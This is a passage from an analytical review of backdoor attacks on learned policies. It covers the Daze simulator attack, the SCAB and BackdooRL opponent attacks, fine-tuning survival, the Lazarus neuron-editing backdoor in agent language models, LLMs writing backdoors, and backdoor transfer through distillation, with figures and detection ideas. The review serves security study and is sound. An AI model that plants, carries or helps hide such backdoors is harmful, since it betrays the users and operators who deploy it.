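TrojanentRL's results varied far more between games. It reached 97% to 100% attack success in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but 30% in Breakout, 31% in Q*bert and 23% in Space Invaders. Breakout has four actions, so an agent acting at random would take the target action 25% of the time. Yet the score with the trigger present fell by 41% in Breakout and by more than 70% in the other two games. The patch evidently disturbed the policy without making it take the target action often. Vyas and colleagues do not report how a clean policy plays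 with the same patch on the screen, so it is unclear how much of this disturbance comes from the backdoor.

TrojanentRL had slightly lower attack success than TrojDRL in four games, slightly higher in Breakout and equal in Beam Rider. Moving the attack into the library therefore made little difference to how well it worked, as one would expect, since the two attacks are nearly the same.

Vyas and colleagues reported 27% attack success for TrojDRL in Breakout. This matches the result of Cui and colleagues, whose evaluation method they followed, but Kiourti and colleagues and Rathbun and colleagues both measured at least 99%. The measured success of the attack evidently depends heavily on how researchers train the policy and count successes. These choices may partly explain InfrectroRL's large lead over TrojDRL in three games, but InfrectroRL's own success rate is close to 100%, so the evidence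 that it works hardly depends on the comparison.

### Fine-tuning and retraining

Many users fine-tune a downloaded policy before they deploy it. Vyas and colleagues did not test whether InfrectroRL's backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning. The nearest evidence is that the backdoor survived BIRD and SHINE, two defences that train the policy further to remove backdoors.

The switch's design gives a reason to expect it to survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the result on the training examples. In the four-pixel example, the neuron's total on an ordinary screen is so far below zero that a small change to a weight would still leave the output at zero. The change wouldn't affect the result, so fine-tuning leaves that weight alone. The same is true along the rest of the path, which carries only zeros. A user could therefore fine-tune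 on clean screens for millions of steps without changing the switch.

InfrectroRL builds on a method for image classifiers, where the theory is more developed. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024) proves, under "mild assumptions", that fine-tuning cannot remove the backdoors this method plants. In experiments, the attack always succeeded and reduced accuracy by less than 3%. The proof does not cover a policy whose actions determine which screens it sees during fine-tuning.

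Ordinary fine-tuning could still break the switch in several ways. Some training methods shrink all weights a little at every step. In the four-pixel example, if the weights shrink by 2.5% and the bias stays the same, the sum for the exact trigger falls from 4 to 3.9 and the switch no longer comes on. The attacker could guard against this with a larger λ. A user who moves the policy to a task with different actions usually replaces the output layer, which cuts the path before it reaches the target action. And if the pattern appears often in the new task, the switch will come on during training, the agent will do badly, and training will start to correct the weights.

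Vyas and colleagues make a stronger claim for TrojanentRL in their abstract, where they write that the backdoor "survives full model retraining". Later in the paper, they add the condition that a compromised component must remain in the training pipeline. Retraining discards everything from the old policy, but the tampered library plants the backdoor again in the new one, even if the new network has a different design.

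A user who replaces the library with a clean copy and trains from scratch gets a clean policy. If the user instead keeps the old weights and fine-tunes them with the clean library, the policy is much like TrojDRL's, with a backdoor that is spread through the trained weights and has no special protection against further training.

| What the user does | InfrectroRL | TrojanentRL |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the policy with a clean library | Untested, but the switch will probably survive | Untested, and the backdoor may weaken |
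| Fine-tunes the policy with the tampered library | Untested, but the switch will probably survive | The library plants the backdoor again |
| Trains from scratch with a clean library | Backdoor gone | Backdoor gone |
| Trains from scratch with the tampered library | Original switch gone | The library plants a new backdoor |

Vyas and colleagues also describe TrojanentRL as completely robust against every defence that retrains or fine-tunes the policy. They infer this by assuming that the defender uses the same tampered code, and did not test it experimentally. That assumption is realistic for a firm that does not suspect its library, but not for an outside auditor who receives only the policy and tests it with other software. A defender may also avoid the tampered code by switching to a training algorithm that does not use a rollout buffer.

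No one appears to have independently replicated either attack. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences, describes both but uses the SleeperNets method to make the backdoored Atari policies for its tests.

### Later work on editing weights

By late 2026, researchers were also repairing robot policies by editing their weights directly. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) corrects a policy that misread its instruction and made a robot let go of objects too early. The correction comes from a formula and needs only six recorded decisions and no further training. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026), a language model identifies the fault from a robot's behaviour and then changes selected rows in one table of the policy's weights. Neither paper plants a backdoor, but both show that a small edit can change what a large robot policy does,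 which InfrectroRL had shown only for policies that play Atari games.

An attacker may no longer need to understand the mathematics either. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five language models the weights of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, along with a written description of the backdoor to plant. The trigger was a white 3×3 patch in the corner of the image. All five models succeeded, although they had no training data and could not run the network while they edited it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed only six of about 235,000 parameters, after which the network classified every triggered test image as a zero. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 94.99%.

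Larger networks were harder to edit. Four of the five language models planted a working backdoor in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. GPT-6 Astra's edit reduced accuracy the least, from 91.96% to 90.53%, while another model's edit cut it to 69.47%. Only GPT-6 Astra also planted a working backdoor in a small language model that sorts news articles. Wang and colleagues evaluated only the edited networks they had, not every attempt, so the results do not show how often a request would work. They did not test reinforcement learning policies, but their digit network receives a small grey image with a white patch in the corner, which is close to InfrectroRL's setting.

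*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed attack of this kind, Lazarus, which targets language models that work as agents, running commands on a computer. Lazarus searches the last layer for dormant neurons, whereas InfrectroRL picks its switch neuron at random and so may destroy something useful. The attacker can silence dormant neurons with almost no effect on the model's normal predictions. The attacker then assigns one of them to each token (piece of text) in a short malicious command, which can download and run a larger program. Each neuron responds only when the trigger and the earlier part of the command are present, and then pushes the model to write the next token.

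The trigger can be ordinary text, such as the name of a software project in the user's request or the name of a server in a program's output. Anyone who can get the agent to read that text can activate the backdoor. Supplying the text is far easier than writing pixels into a robot's camera image.

In one model with 8 billion parameters, Zeng and colleagues edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the layer, using 23 example sessions. The edited model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to backdoor, with a success rate of 51% using 23 examples and 83.7% using about 2,400. The researchers measured these rates by checking what the models would write next in recorded sessions, not by letting agents act freely. The edits slightly reduced performance in normal use. The edited Qwen model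 completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original.

Editing so few neurons leaves traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights, without needing a clean copy for comparison. It caught 91.4% of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of 31 clean ones. That false alarm rate would be a problem for a large model hub. If 10 of 10,000 checkpoints were tampered with, the detector would catch about nine and flag about 970 clean ones. All the edited checkpoints came from this one attack on three base models, so the detector may do worse against other edits.

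When the original is available, comparing the checkpoint with it is a simpler test. Zeng and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while a backdoor of this kind changes a few weights a lot. The comparison should also expose InfrectroRL's switch, as described for a fully connected network, because one first-layer neuron would have lost its connections to nearly the whole screen.

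## A malicious simulator: the Daze attack

Suppose the warehouse firm trains the robot on its own machine, with a clean library and a reward function that its own engineers wrote, but in a simulator that someone else has altered. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues show that the simulator alone can plant a backdoor, through an attack they call Daze.

The attacker has to get the firm to use the simulator, for example by publishing it as a free package or offering it as a cloud service. After deployment, someone must show the robot the trigger. In the physical tests this meant hanging up a piece of foam.

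### Why earlier attacks fail here

With a simulator such as MuJoCo, the user's code computes the reward, so a tampered copy of the simulator can't change the reward and doesn't receive it. TrojDRL and SleeperNets plant their backdoors by writing false rewards, and Q-Incept also has to read the true rewards to find the steps that went well. SleeperNets and Q-Incept also alter each episode after it has ended, whereas a simulator must return each state before the rest of the episode has happened.

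The attacker also doesn't know the task. One customer might use a robotics simulator to train a warehouse robot, and another might use the same simulator to train a mechanical arm, so the attack can't depend on knowledge of what either customer rewards.

Malicious code in a simulator running on the user's computer could search memory for the rewards. Daze does not require this, because it only does things that simulators ordinarily do. It would therefore also work from a remote server or from inside a sandbox that isolates the simulator from the rest of the machine.

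Two earlier papers came close to this. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker who changes only what follows each action can sometimes force an agent to learn a chosen policy. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021), the attacker sits between the agent and the environment. Whenever the agent departs from the attacker's chosen policy, the attacker replaces its action with the worst one available, so that following the policy appears to be the best choice. Neither attack has a trigger, and both need information about rewards. Liu and Lai also have to assume that the chosen policy is not the worst possible, because the environment carries out the agent's actions when it follows that policy. Daze doesn't need this assumption, because the target action never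 takes effect during training.

### Obey, or lose control for a while

Daze adds two kinds of marked observation to the training. A triggered observation contains the trigger. A dazed observation contains some other fixed change, such as added noise, and means that the agent has lost control of its movements. In the theoretical version, the simulator follows these rules:

| Observation | Agent's choice | Action the simulator carries out | Next observation |
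|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any | The chosen action | Triggered with probability β, otherwise ordinary |
| Triggered | Target action | What the policy would have done without the trigger | Ordinary |
| Triggered | Anything else | A random action | Dazed |
| Dazed | Any | A random action | Dazed with probability p, otherwise ordinary |

Say the target action is "full speed ahead", and the trigger appears just as the warehouse robot needs to turn left to avoid a shelf. If the robot chooses full speed ahead, the simulator ignores the command, and the robot turns left as it would have done anyway. If the robot chooses to turn left, the simulator makes random moves instead for a while, and the robot may well hit the shelf. The firm's own code then detects the collision and deducts points, which teaches the robot that turning left was a mistake.

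With a continuation probability p of 0.9, the expected number of steps in the dazed state is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

With the random move on the triggered step, that makes eleven random moves on average. If sensible driving earns 1 point a step and random driving earns nothing, disobeying loses about 11 points before discounting. If the firm awarded 1,000 points a step, the loss would be about 11,000. The attacker doesn't have to set the size of the penalty, because it scales with the user's own rewards. Daze therefore avoids the problem that made TrojDRL's fixed bonus fail.

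After deployment, the policy's commands go directly to the wheels instead of through the simulator. The robot learned in training that commanding full speed ahead is harmless when the trigger is in view, but the same command now drives it forward at full speed.

A simulator can't query the policy to learn what it would have done without the trigger. In the practical version of the attack, when the agent takes the attacker's target action, the simulator therefore returns the same state with the trigger removed and does not advance the physics. The agent then chooses again from an ordinary observation.

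The practical version also replaces the random length of the dazed phase with a fixed rule. The number of random moves is k times the distance between the agent's action and the target action, rounded up, with k = 8 in the experiments. In an Atari game, where an action is either right or wrong, a wrong one triggers eight random moves. A robot's motor commands usually run from −1 to 1, and the distance is the largest gap in any one command. A gap of 0.5 leads to four random moves and the maximum gap of 2 leads to sixteen, so the agent can tell when its actions are getting closer to the target.

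### What the theorems prove

Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state and is optimal for the user's real task in ordinary states. With continuous actions, an action counts as the target action if it is within a set distance of it.

In outline, the argument is that agents that always obey never enter the dazed phase, so they can earn as much as they could in an honest simulator. An agent that sometimes disobeys earns what a policy that occasionally acts at random would earn in the honest task. So if acting at random is never optimal in that task, disobeying is never optimal in the malicious simulator.

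That "if" is the main assumption. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable when, in every state s,

V(s) > average of Q(s, a) over random actions a

In words, following a reasonable policy must beat making one random move and then following it. The paper assumes that for every unreasonable policy there is a reasonable one with a higher value in every state. This condition is quite strong as written, although the paper describes it as fairly weak. For example, suppose a robot drives down a one-way aisle, and its policy acts at random at the entrance but perfectly afterwards. This policy is unreasonable, but no other policy can do better at the far end, so the condition fails. The proof appears to need only the milder requirement that no optimal policy is unreasonable, which this task can satisfy.

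Even the milder version fails wherever every action is equally good. Rathbun and colleagues give the example of two equally long routes to the same place. They argue that the results will probably still hold, because a dazed agent is likely to wander into states where random moves do hurt. This is plausible for most robots, but only if the dazed phase lasts long enough. In Breakout, eight random moves while the ball is far from the paddle may not affect the score.

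The proof also assumes that the agent receives the reward for the action the simulator carried out, but in practice the user's code may have access only to the action the agent chose. If that code penalizes motor effort, it will penalize the target action even though nothing moved. A small penalty would matter little compared with a crash.

### Results in simulation

The main tests use PPO, a popular training algorithm. Each figure below averages five training runs, with 100 episodes per run. The first three tasks come from MuJoCo and involve a two-legged runner, a one-legged hopper and an arm that reaches for a point. In these tasks, the target action sets every motor command to −1, which makes the robot fall over or stop. The other two tasks are simulated versions of the physical tests described later. The first number in each cell is attack success, the share of triggered states in which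 every command is within 0.2 of the target. The second is the average return without the trigger.

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% / 1,628 | 20.3% / 604 | 3.3% / 1,511 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% / 2,322 | 25.6% / 985 | 7.5% / 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% / −5.1 | 65.5% / −15.8 | 0.0% / −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% / 227 | 65.5% / 224 | 99.8% / 159 | 238 |
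| Waiter | 93.2% / 393 | 5.4% / 375 | 74.5% / 404 | 441 |

All three attacks used a poisoning rate of 1%. Daze also altered the steps on which the agent was dazed, which made up an additional 0.19% (Reacher) to 2.3% (Intersection) of all steps. Rathbun and colleagues say the other two attacks did no better when their poisoning rates were raised to compensate.

Daze beat TrojDRL and SleeperNets by a wide margin in MuJoCo, even though both could read and write rewards. The margin is less impressive than it looks because both rivals were built for short lists of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous commands. Their adaptation uses a bonus that depends on the distance from the target, and they acknowledge that reward attacks may need a better one. Daze's own success rates do not depend on the comparison.

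The trigger in the MuJoCo tests is an extra yes-or-no entry at the end of the list of sensor readings. The tests show that a policy can learn the rule, but only someone able to write into the robot's input could use this trigger.

The length of the punishment mattered more than how often the trigger appeared. In Hopper, with k = 1, a disobedient agent lost control for at most two steps, and attack success stayed between 25% and 40%. With k = 16, attack success reached 95.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.25%. Raising the rate to 2% with k still at 16 lowered attack success to 85.8% and cut the average return to 1,408, about a third below normal.

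Daze did even better against TD3, an algorithm that learns from its estimates of how good the next state is. The attack's success rate was at least 99.5% in all three MuJoCo tasks. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that TD3 soon learns that dazed states are bad and lowers its estimate of any action that leads to one. Without the trigger, the agents still performed well in Half Cheetah and Reacher. The Hopper comparison is doubtful because the table gives exactly the same trigger-free return and spread for TD3 as for PPO, which looks like a copying error.

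Tests in four Atari games used a 6×6 checkerboard in the corner of the screen as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Agents poisoned with Daze took the target action in 97.6% to 99.9% of triggered states. The rate was 100% in every game for SleeperNets, at least 99.2% for Q-Incept, and between 88.2% and 98.6% for TrojDRL. SleeperNets had full control over the rewards in these tests, which it did not have in the Q-Incept comparison. Clean performance under Daze was close to normal in Q*bert, Pacman and Breakout, and higher than the untampered agents' in Frogger.

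Daze scored lowest in Breakout. The gap was much larger with DQN, an older algorithm. At the same poisoning rate, success was 96.5% in Q*bert but 74.1% in Breakout, with wide variation between runs. Raising the rate to 1% increased success in Breakout to 90.1%. Breakout is the easy case for attacks that use rewards, because wrong moves do the agent so little harm there. But Daze uses wrong moves to punish the agent, so its punishment is probably weak in Breakout.

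### From the simulator to a real robot

Rathbun and colleagues then moved poisoned policies onto physical robots. In their Intersection task, two small wheeled robots, both Turtlebot2s, approach a crossing from different sides. One follows a fixed script, stopping for a random time and then driving straight on or turning right with equal probability. The other runs the learned policy and should wait until the way is clear. The policy receives the last eight images from a depth camera, which measures distance, and sets the speeds of the robot's two wheels.

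The researchers trained the policy for two million steps in PyBullet. The reward function gave 200 points for reaching the far side and deducted 100 for a collision, with smaller penalties for entering too early or coming within 0.6 metres of the other robot. The trigger was a small plus-shaped object in front of the camera, and the target action was full speed on both wheels. During training, the simulator slightly varied the object's position, size and pixel values so that the backdoored policy would still respond to an imperfect copy. For the physical test, the researchers cut a plus out of foam and hung it from the ceiling.

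The robot waited and crossed safely when there was no foam, but drove into the other robot when the foam was present. In one filmed run it began to stop, then detected the foam and continued into the crash. Recorded speeds show it accelerating forward and almost never turning. A second test used a Fetch robot, a larger machine with an arm, which had to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. When the foam appeared, the Fetch robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

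The physical evidence consists of this video and speed recordings from two runs in each task, with and without the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues give no number of trials and no success rate for the real robots. The 92.3% and 93.2% in the table come from simulation and don't measure how often the foam would work in a real room. The rooms were also unusually favorable for the test, since they had almost the same dimensions as their simulated versions and flat walls on all sides to hide background objects. The tests establish that a backdoor planted by a simulator can carry over to a physical robot, but not how reliably.

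Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, do give success rates on hardware. Their attacker poisons 5% of the training steps, and the trigger is a printed patch on the floor. They trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on a TurtleBot3 whose control software limited its speed, smoothed its movements and braked before obstacles. The robot carried out the target behaviour in 83.5% of trials with their own attack, 57.0% with BadRL, 34.5% with TrojDRL and 21.3% with SleeperNets. They did not test Daze, and they too do not report the number of trials.

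Huang and colleagues blame the low scores partly on the robot's safety software, which weakens abrupt commands, and partly on the camera, which sees a printed patch differently each time. When they trained their own attack with a single fixed patch instead of many computer-generated variants, its success rate fell to 43.4%. Since the safety software stayed on in every test, the results don't separate the two causes. They are mildly reassuring for the warehouse firm, because an independent braking system is sensible to have anyway and should catch a command like "full speed ahead".

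There is still little evidence from real hardware. *StepTrigger* (September 2026) describes a backdoor in a legged robot that activates when the robot walks over a particular patch of rough ground. The backdoor was tested only in simulation, and the results depended on the shape of the patch and the details of the simulated physics.

### What the user could notice

Under Daze, actions sometimes don't have their usual effect. For example, the robot commands a left turn but turns right, and this happens for several steps in a row. This leaves plenty of evidence, since in the Half Cheetah runs about 20,000 of the two million steps (1%) were triggered and about 40,000 (2%) were dazed.

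A user with a trusted copy of the simulator could look for dazed steps by repeating recorded actions from the same states in the trusted copy and comparing the outcomes. In Hopper, only 0.3% of steps were dazed, but a check of 1,000 random steps would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), and a check of 3,000 would almost never miss them all. This would work well against a doctored copy of MuJoCo, since the original is freely available, but it wouldn't help with a new simulator that was malicious from the start.

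The practical version of the attack also leaves a trace each time the agent takes the target action, because the simulator returns the same state without advancing the physics. A robot moving at a metre a second should not be in exactly the same place one step later.

Rathbun and colleagues did not test these or any other checks. They expect detection to be hard, mainly because of domain randomisation, the common practice of varying a simulator's images and physics so that the policy will cope with the real world. Legitimate simulators therefore add noise to camera images and disturb the robot's actions. The researchers' depth camera sometimes returned blank patches when it faced bright objects, and a legitimate simulator might reproduce that fault. A plus-shaped blank or a burst of noise would not stand out much among such effects. Large projects also run hundreds or thousands of simulations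 at once, and nobody watches them.

A user can test for this by switching the randomisation off, since any action that still goes astray needs another explanation. The attacker could respond by making Daze active only while randomisation is on, and the user would then have to look for a pattern in the disturbances. Ordinary noise occurs regardless of what the agent does, whereas Daze's random moves follow one particular marking and stop if the agent chooses one particular action. Rathbun and colleagues say future detectors should look for this correlation, but warn that false alarms will be difficult to avoid.

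They think existing defences offer little help. BIRD and similar methods compare a suspect policy's inputs with clean training data, and a user whose only simulator is malicious has no such data. For now they recommend simulators whose source code the user can read, but concede that reading it may not be enough. The attack is only a few lines long, and a competent attacker would hide it in the randomisation code. A firm that downloads an already trained robot model can't do even this check, because it may never learn which simulator the model was trained in.

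## A borrowed opponent that teaches a backdoor: the SCAB attack

A robot that shares its aisles with other vehicles needs some to train against, even in a trustworthy simulator. The warehouse firm could download a trained policy to drive them during training, then delete it. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu and colleagues show that such an opponent can plant a backdoor in the policy trained against it, an attack they call SCAB (Supply-Chain Backdoor).

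The attacker only has to get the opponent into the firm's training runs. The opponent never reads or changes the firm's weights, observations or rewards, and it plays by the rules of the game. The trigger is a short series of the opponent's moves. After deployment, anyone who controls another player or vehicle that the policy can observe can make those moves without touching the policy's cameras or software.

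### Losing on purpose as a reward

The malicious opponent has three parts: a policy that plays normally, a policy trained to lose quickly, and a detector that infers which action the victim has just taken. It needs the detector because a player usually sees the game state but not the other player's action. A small program switches between four states, which Liu and colleagues call winning, triggering, observing and rewarding.

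One of the test games is Surround, an Atari game in which two players steer lines that leave walls behind them, and whoever crashes loses the round. Suppose the attacker has chosen a quick zigzag as the trigger and "turn up" as the target action. The opponent starts in the winning state, where it plays as well as it can. At some point it switches to the triggering state and makes the zigzag. It then enters the observing state, where the detector uses the victim's new position to determine which way the victim turned. If the victim turned up, the opponent enters the rewarding state and the losing policy takes control, soon crashing. The game gives the victim a point, which the firm's own code records as a legitimate reward. If the victim did anything else, the opponent returns to the winning state.

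Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the players are evenly matched, so a round is worth 0 on average. Against an opponent that kept trying, turning up would cut the victim's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, for an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. But during training the opponent throws the round, and the victim wins perhaps 95% of the time, for an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Turning up after the zigzag therefore looks 0.9 better than playing on normally. After deployment, a real opponent makes the zigzag but does not throw the round, so turning up gives the victim an average of −0.4.

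Daze, the simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues, also leaves the user's reward function unchanged, but it punishes disobedience, whereas SCAB rewards obedience. In both, the incentive grows with the user's own rewards. SCAB's maximum incentive is lower, though, because it can't exceed the victim's reward for defeating the opponent. If turning upward would crash the victim at once, the opponent has no chance to lose that round on purpose.

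Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already studied how far an attacker can steer a learner by controlling only the other player. Their attack has no trigger and is meant to make the learner follow a chosen policy all the time. In their small example, both players move at once. The learner earns 1 for matching the other player's choice of *a* or *b*, a fixed amount r for doing nothing, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing. If the other player picks *a* with probability p, then choosing *a* earns p on average and choosing *b* earns 1 − p. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the attack is impossible unless r is above 0.5. An attacker who could edit rewards could avoid this limit by raising r above 1.

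Mohammadi and colleagues also prove that deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every case. A SCAB opponent has more options than the player in this example because it can respond after seeing what the victim did, but an attacker still can't assume that every target action can be taught.

### Strength against stealth

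The attacker tunes SCAB with two parameters, one for how often the opponent plays the trigger and one for how much it deliberately loses afterward. Raising the first gives the victim more chances to learn the backdoor, and raising the second makes each chance more valuable. Both also make the opponent weaker and its play stranger, so a firm that downloaded it as a strong opponent might notice that it keeps throwing games. Liu and colleagues varied only the first parameter in their experiments, so the second's effect on this trade-off is untested.

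One measurable side effect of the attack is longer episodes. In Surround, they were about 48% longer, probably because a match lasts several rounds and an opponent that deliberately loses some keeps the score closer. A user who logged episode lengths could notice this, but only by comparing them with episodes against an honest opponent of similar strength.

### How well it works

Liu and colleagues altered only 3% of the training data and achieved an attack success rate (the share of triggers after which the victim takes the target action) above 90%. The victim's return fell by 80%. Altering 3% of the data is small for an attack with so little access, but it is 120 times the rate that TrojDRL needed when it could rewrite states and rewards directly.

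Both headline results are best cases. Liu and colleagues got above 90% in only one of the 12 settings they tested, and the weakest result was 31.4%. In a game with five moves, an agent acting at random would take the target action 20% of the time, so the weakest result may be only a slight bias. The return fell by more than 80% only when the trigger proportion was 30%, and a rival who repeats the same odd manoeuvre that often is no longer subtle. In a real contest, an attacker would more likely save the trigger for a few decisive moments, and these results give little indication of how much damage that would do.

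Liu and colleagues also extended the attack to games with more than two players, to continuous actions and to cooperative tasks. In a cooperative task the partners share the score, so a malicious partner cannot reward the victim by losing and presumably has to reward it by helping. Fine-tuning was a weak defence, lowering the trigger's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

### BackdooRL: the same trigger with a dishonest trainer

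Before SCAB, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) used an opponent's moves as a trigger in *BACKDOORL*. They planted backdoors in policies that control simulated two-legged and four-legged robots in races and wrestling matches. Their attacker trains the victim policy, either as a contractor or to publish it for download, and so has all the access that the SCAB attacker lacks.

The researchers first trained a policy to lose fast. At each step it received c − R, where R is the normal reward and c is a negative constant, so its total reward was highest when it did badly and the game ended quickly. Speed mattered because the victim has to remember a trigger that has already ended. They then recorded games by a hard-coded player that used a normal policy until it was triggered and the losing policy afterwards. Finally, they trained a single LSTM, a network with memory, to imitate those recordings.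 SCAB also uses a policy trained to lose, but in SCAB the attacker's own player loses, and only during training.

The trigger in the main tests was the opponent standing still for a while. The table gives the victim's win rates over 1,000 games.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (two-legged) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
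| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

In the two-legged race, the trigger mostly produced ties, which rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. The victim won less often, but its losses also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%. The experiment lacks a useful control, because the clean agents faced only normal opponents. A pause by one player changes a wrestling match even if the other has no backdoor, so some of the change in Sumo may have nothing to do with the attack.

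Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each victim on 1,000 normal games, which helped in three of the four environments. A further 500 rounds of training changed the win rates by only about one percentage point. They suggest that the trigger appears too rarely in normal games for the victim to unlearn its response.

BackdooRL also needed far more poisoned data than SCAB. In the four-legged race, the victim still won 44.2% of triggered games at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 26.0% at a rate of 40%. The two attacks can't be ranked on these figures, because SCAB makes the victim take a single action while BackdooRL makes it lose a whole game.

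Cooperative teams have similar weaknesses. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attack that backdoors one member of a team in a game such as StarCraft. When an enemy unit makes a short series of moves, that member acts to make its whole team lose. The attacker has to alter rewards during training. According to *BLAST* (2025), earlier attacks on teams either poison every member, need an extra network at run time to activate the backdoor, or ignore how the agents affect one another.

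For defenders, Chen and colleagues treat the search for triggers made of another agent's moves as a planning problem.

### What people actually train against

SCAB matters only if people train against opponents they did not make. They often do, but in published work these opponents are mostly hand-written programs. The best agent in *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a study of a small strategy game, trained against borrowed bots, including CoacAI, the winner of the game's 2020 competition. The agent won 91% of its games against the full set of test opponents. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) still uses the game's scripted bots as a ladder of practice opponents. It also uses neural policies trained by other people, but as test opponents.

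Researchers who want varied partners for cooperative tasks usually make their own. One common method, described in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), is to run the same training several times from different random starting points and keep checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of each run. This gives a mix of weak and strong partners.

Downloading a neural opponent is easy, though. A single command fetches the two-a-side football policy that Zheng describes in *poca SoccerTwos*, which was trained from scratch without any outside policy. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* presents a tool that matches agents from its hub against one another to rank them. These agents have stopped learning, so a malicious one can't teach its opponent a backdoor during a match.

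Driving is a closer match to the scenario. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) comes with driving agents that anyone can download and use as traffic in GPUDrive, a simulator with about 160,000 recorded road scenes. Nothing suggests that these agents are malicious, but a company that trained a new driving policy among them would be relying on strangers' policies in the way SCAB exploits.

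Scripted bots are common, which may help the attacker. SCAB's opponent has to come as a program that switches between policies, and a plain checkpoint of weights can't do this by itself. Wang and colleagues rejected an explicit "if triggered" branch for their victim because anyone who read the code would spot it. But a hand-written strategy bot consists largely of conditional branches, and one more that occasionally makes it play badly could pass for a bug. Alternatively, an attacker might train a single network to imitate the whole program, as BackdooRL did with its victim, although the network would also have to detect the victim's action.

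### Mixed opponents and self-play

Training against several opponents should weaken the attack, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. Liu and colleagues' evidence for their claims about diverse opponents comes from two appendices, and they did not train a victim against a mix of malicious and honest opponents.

If the firm uses ten opponents equally often and one is malicious, the altered share of its training data falls from 3% to roughly 0.3%. The attacker could make up for this by altering 30% of that one opponent's play, but that would be much easier to notice. Honest opponents may also make the trigger moves by chance, and the victim would then learn that the target action earns no extra reward. The attacker could avoid this by choosing a rarer trigger.

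How a user picks opponents also affects the attack. *PopGen* (2026) trains a cooperative agent with a fixed population of partners and more often selects the ones the agent does badly with. In a competitive game, this rule would give less training time to an opponent that keeps losing on purpose. An attacker could respond by making the opponent unusually strong whenever it isn't rewarding the target action.

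In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself, without an outside opponent. This can produce strong policies. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that cars trained by self-play in the Gigaflow driving simulator covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The paper's own self-play policies, trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia, do not reach that standard. In cooperative tasks, agents trained only with their own copies can develop habits that unfamiliar partners do not share, so a user may have good reasons to want outside partners. Self-play also offers no protection if the starting checkpoint already has a backdoor.

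### Teachers that pass on a backdoor

A borrowed policy can also serve as a teacher. In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to imitate an existing one. Two papers from late 2026 examine on-policy distillation of language models. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher rates each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. For a token v, the feedback is

r(v) = log π_teacher(v) − log π_student(v)

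Training makes tokens with positive feedback more likely. Suppose the prompt contains a trigger word, and a backdoored teacher gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 90%, while the student gives it 1%. The feedback is log(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5, which strongly pushes the student toward that word. Unlike a SCAB opponent, the teacher indicates the target action directly.

The attacker publishes the teacher and needs a few prompts with the trigger to appear in the student's training data. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used uncommon but ordinary words as triggers, such as "procure" in place of "order", so anyone who can write a prompt can activate the backdoor. With the trigger in 2% of training prompts, one student gave the harmful answer to 89.2% of triggered requests. Three older kinds of distillation, which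 train on fixed answers from the teacher, reached 53% to 62%. The stronger attack also caused harmful answers more often when the trigger was absent, in 15.8% of those requests.

Discarding the student's harmful answers before the teacher rated them did not stop the transfer. The backdoor almost disappeared when Fu and colleagues removed the differences between the teacher's probabilities for matching prompts with and without the trigger. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat that experiment.

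Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, used teachers that were meant to make the student safer. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the student with 3 billion parameters complied with about 67% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and the student with 7 billion complied with about 50%. Without the trigger, both complied with fewer than 5%, a lower rate than before the training, so a standard safety test would have recorded an improvement.

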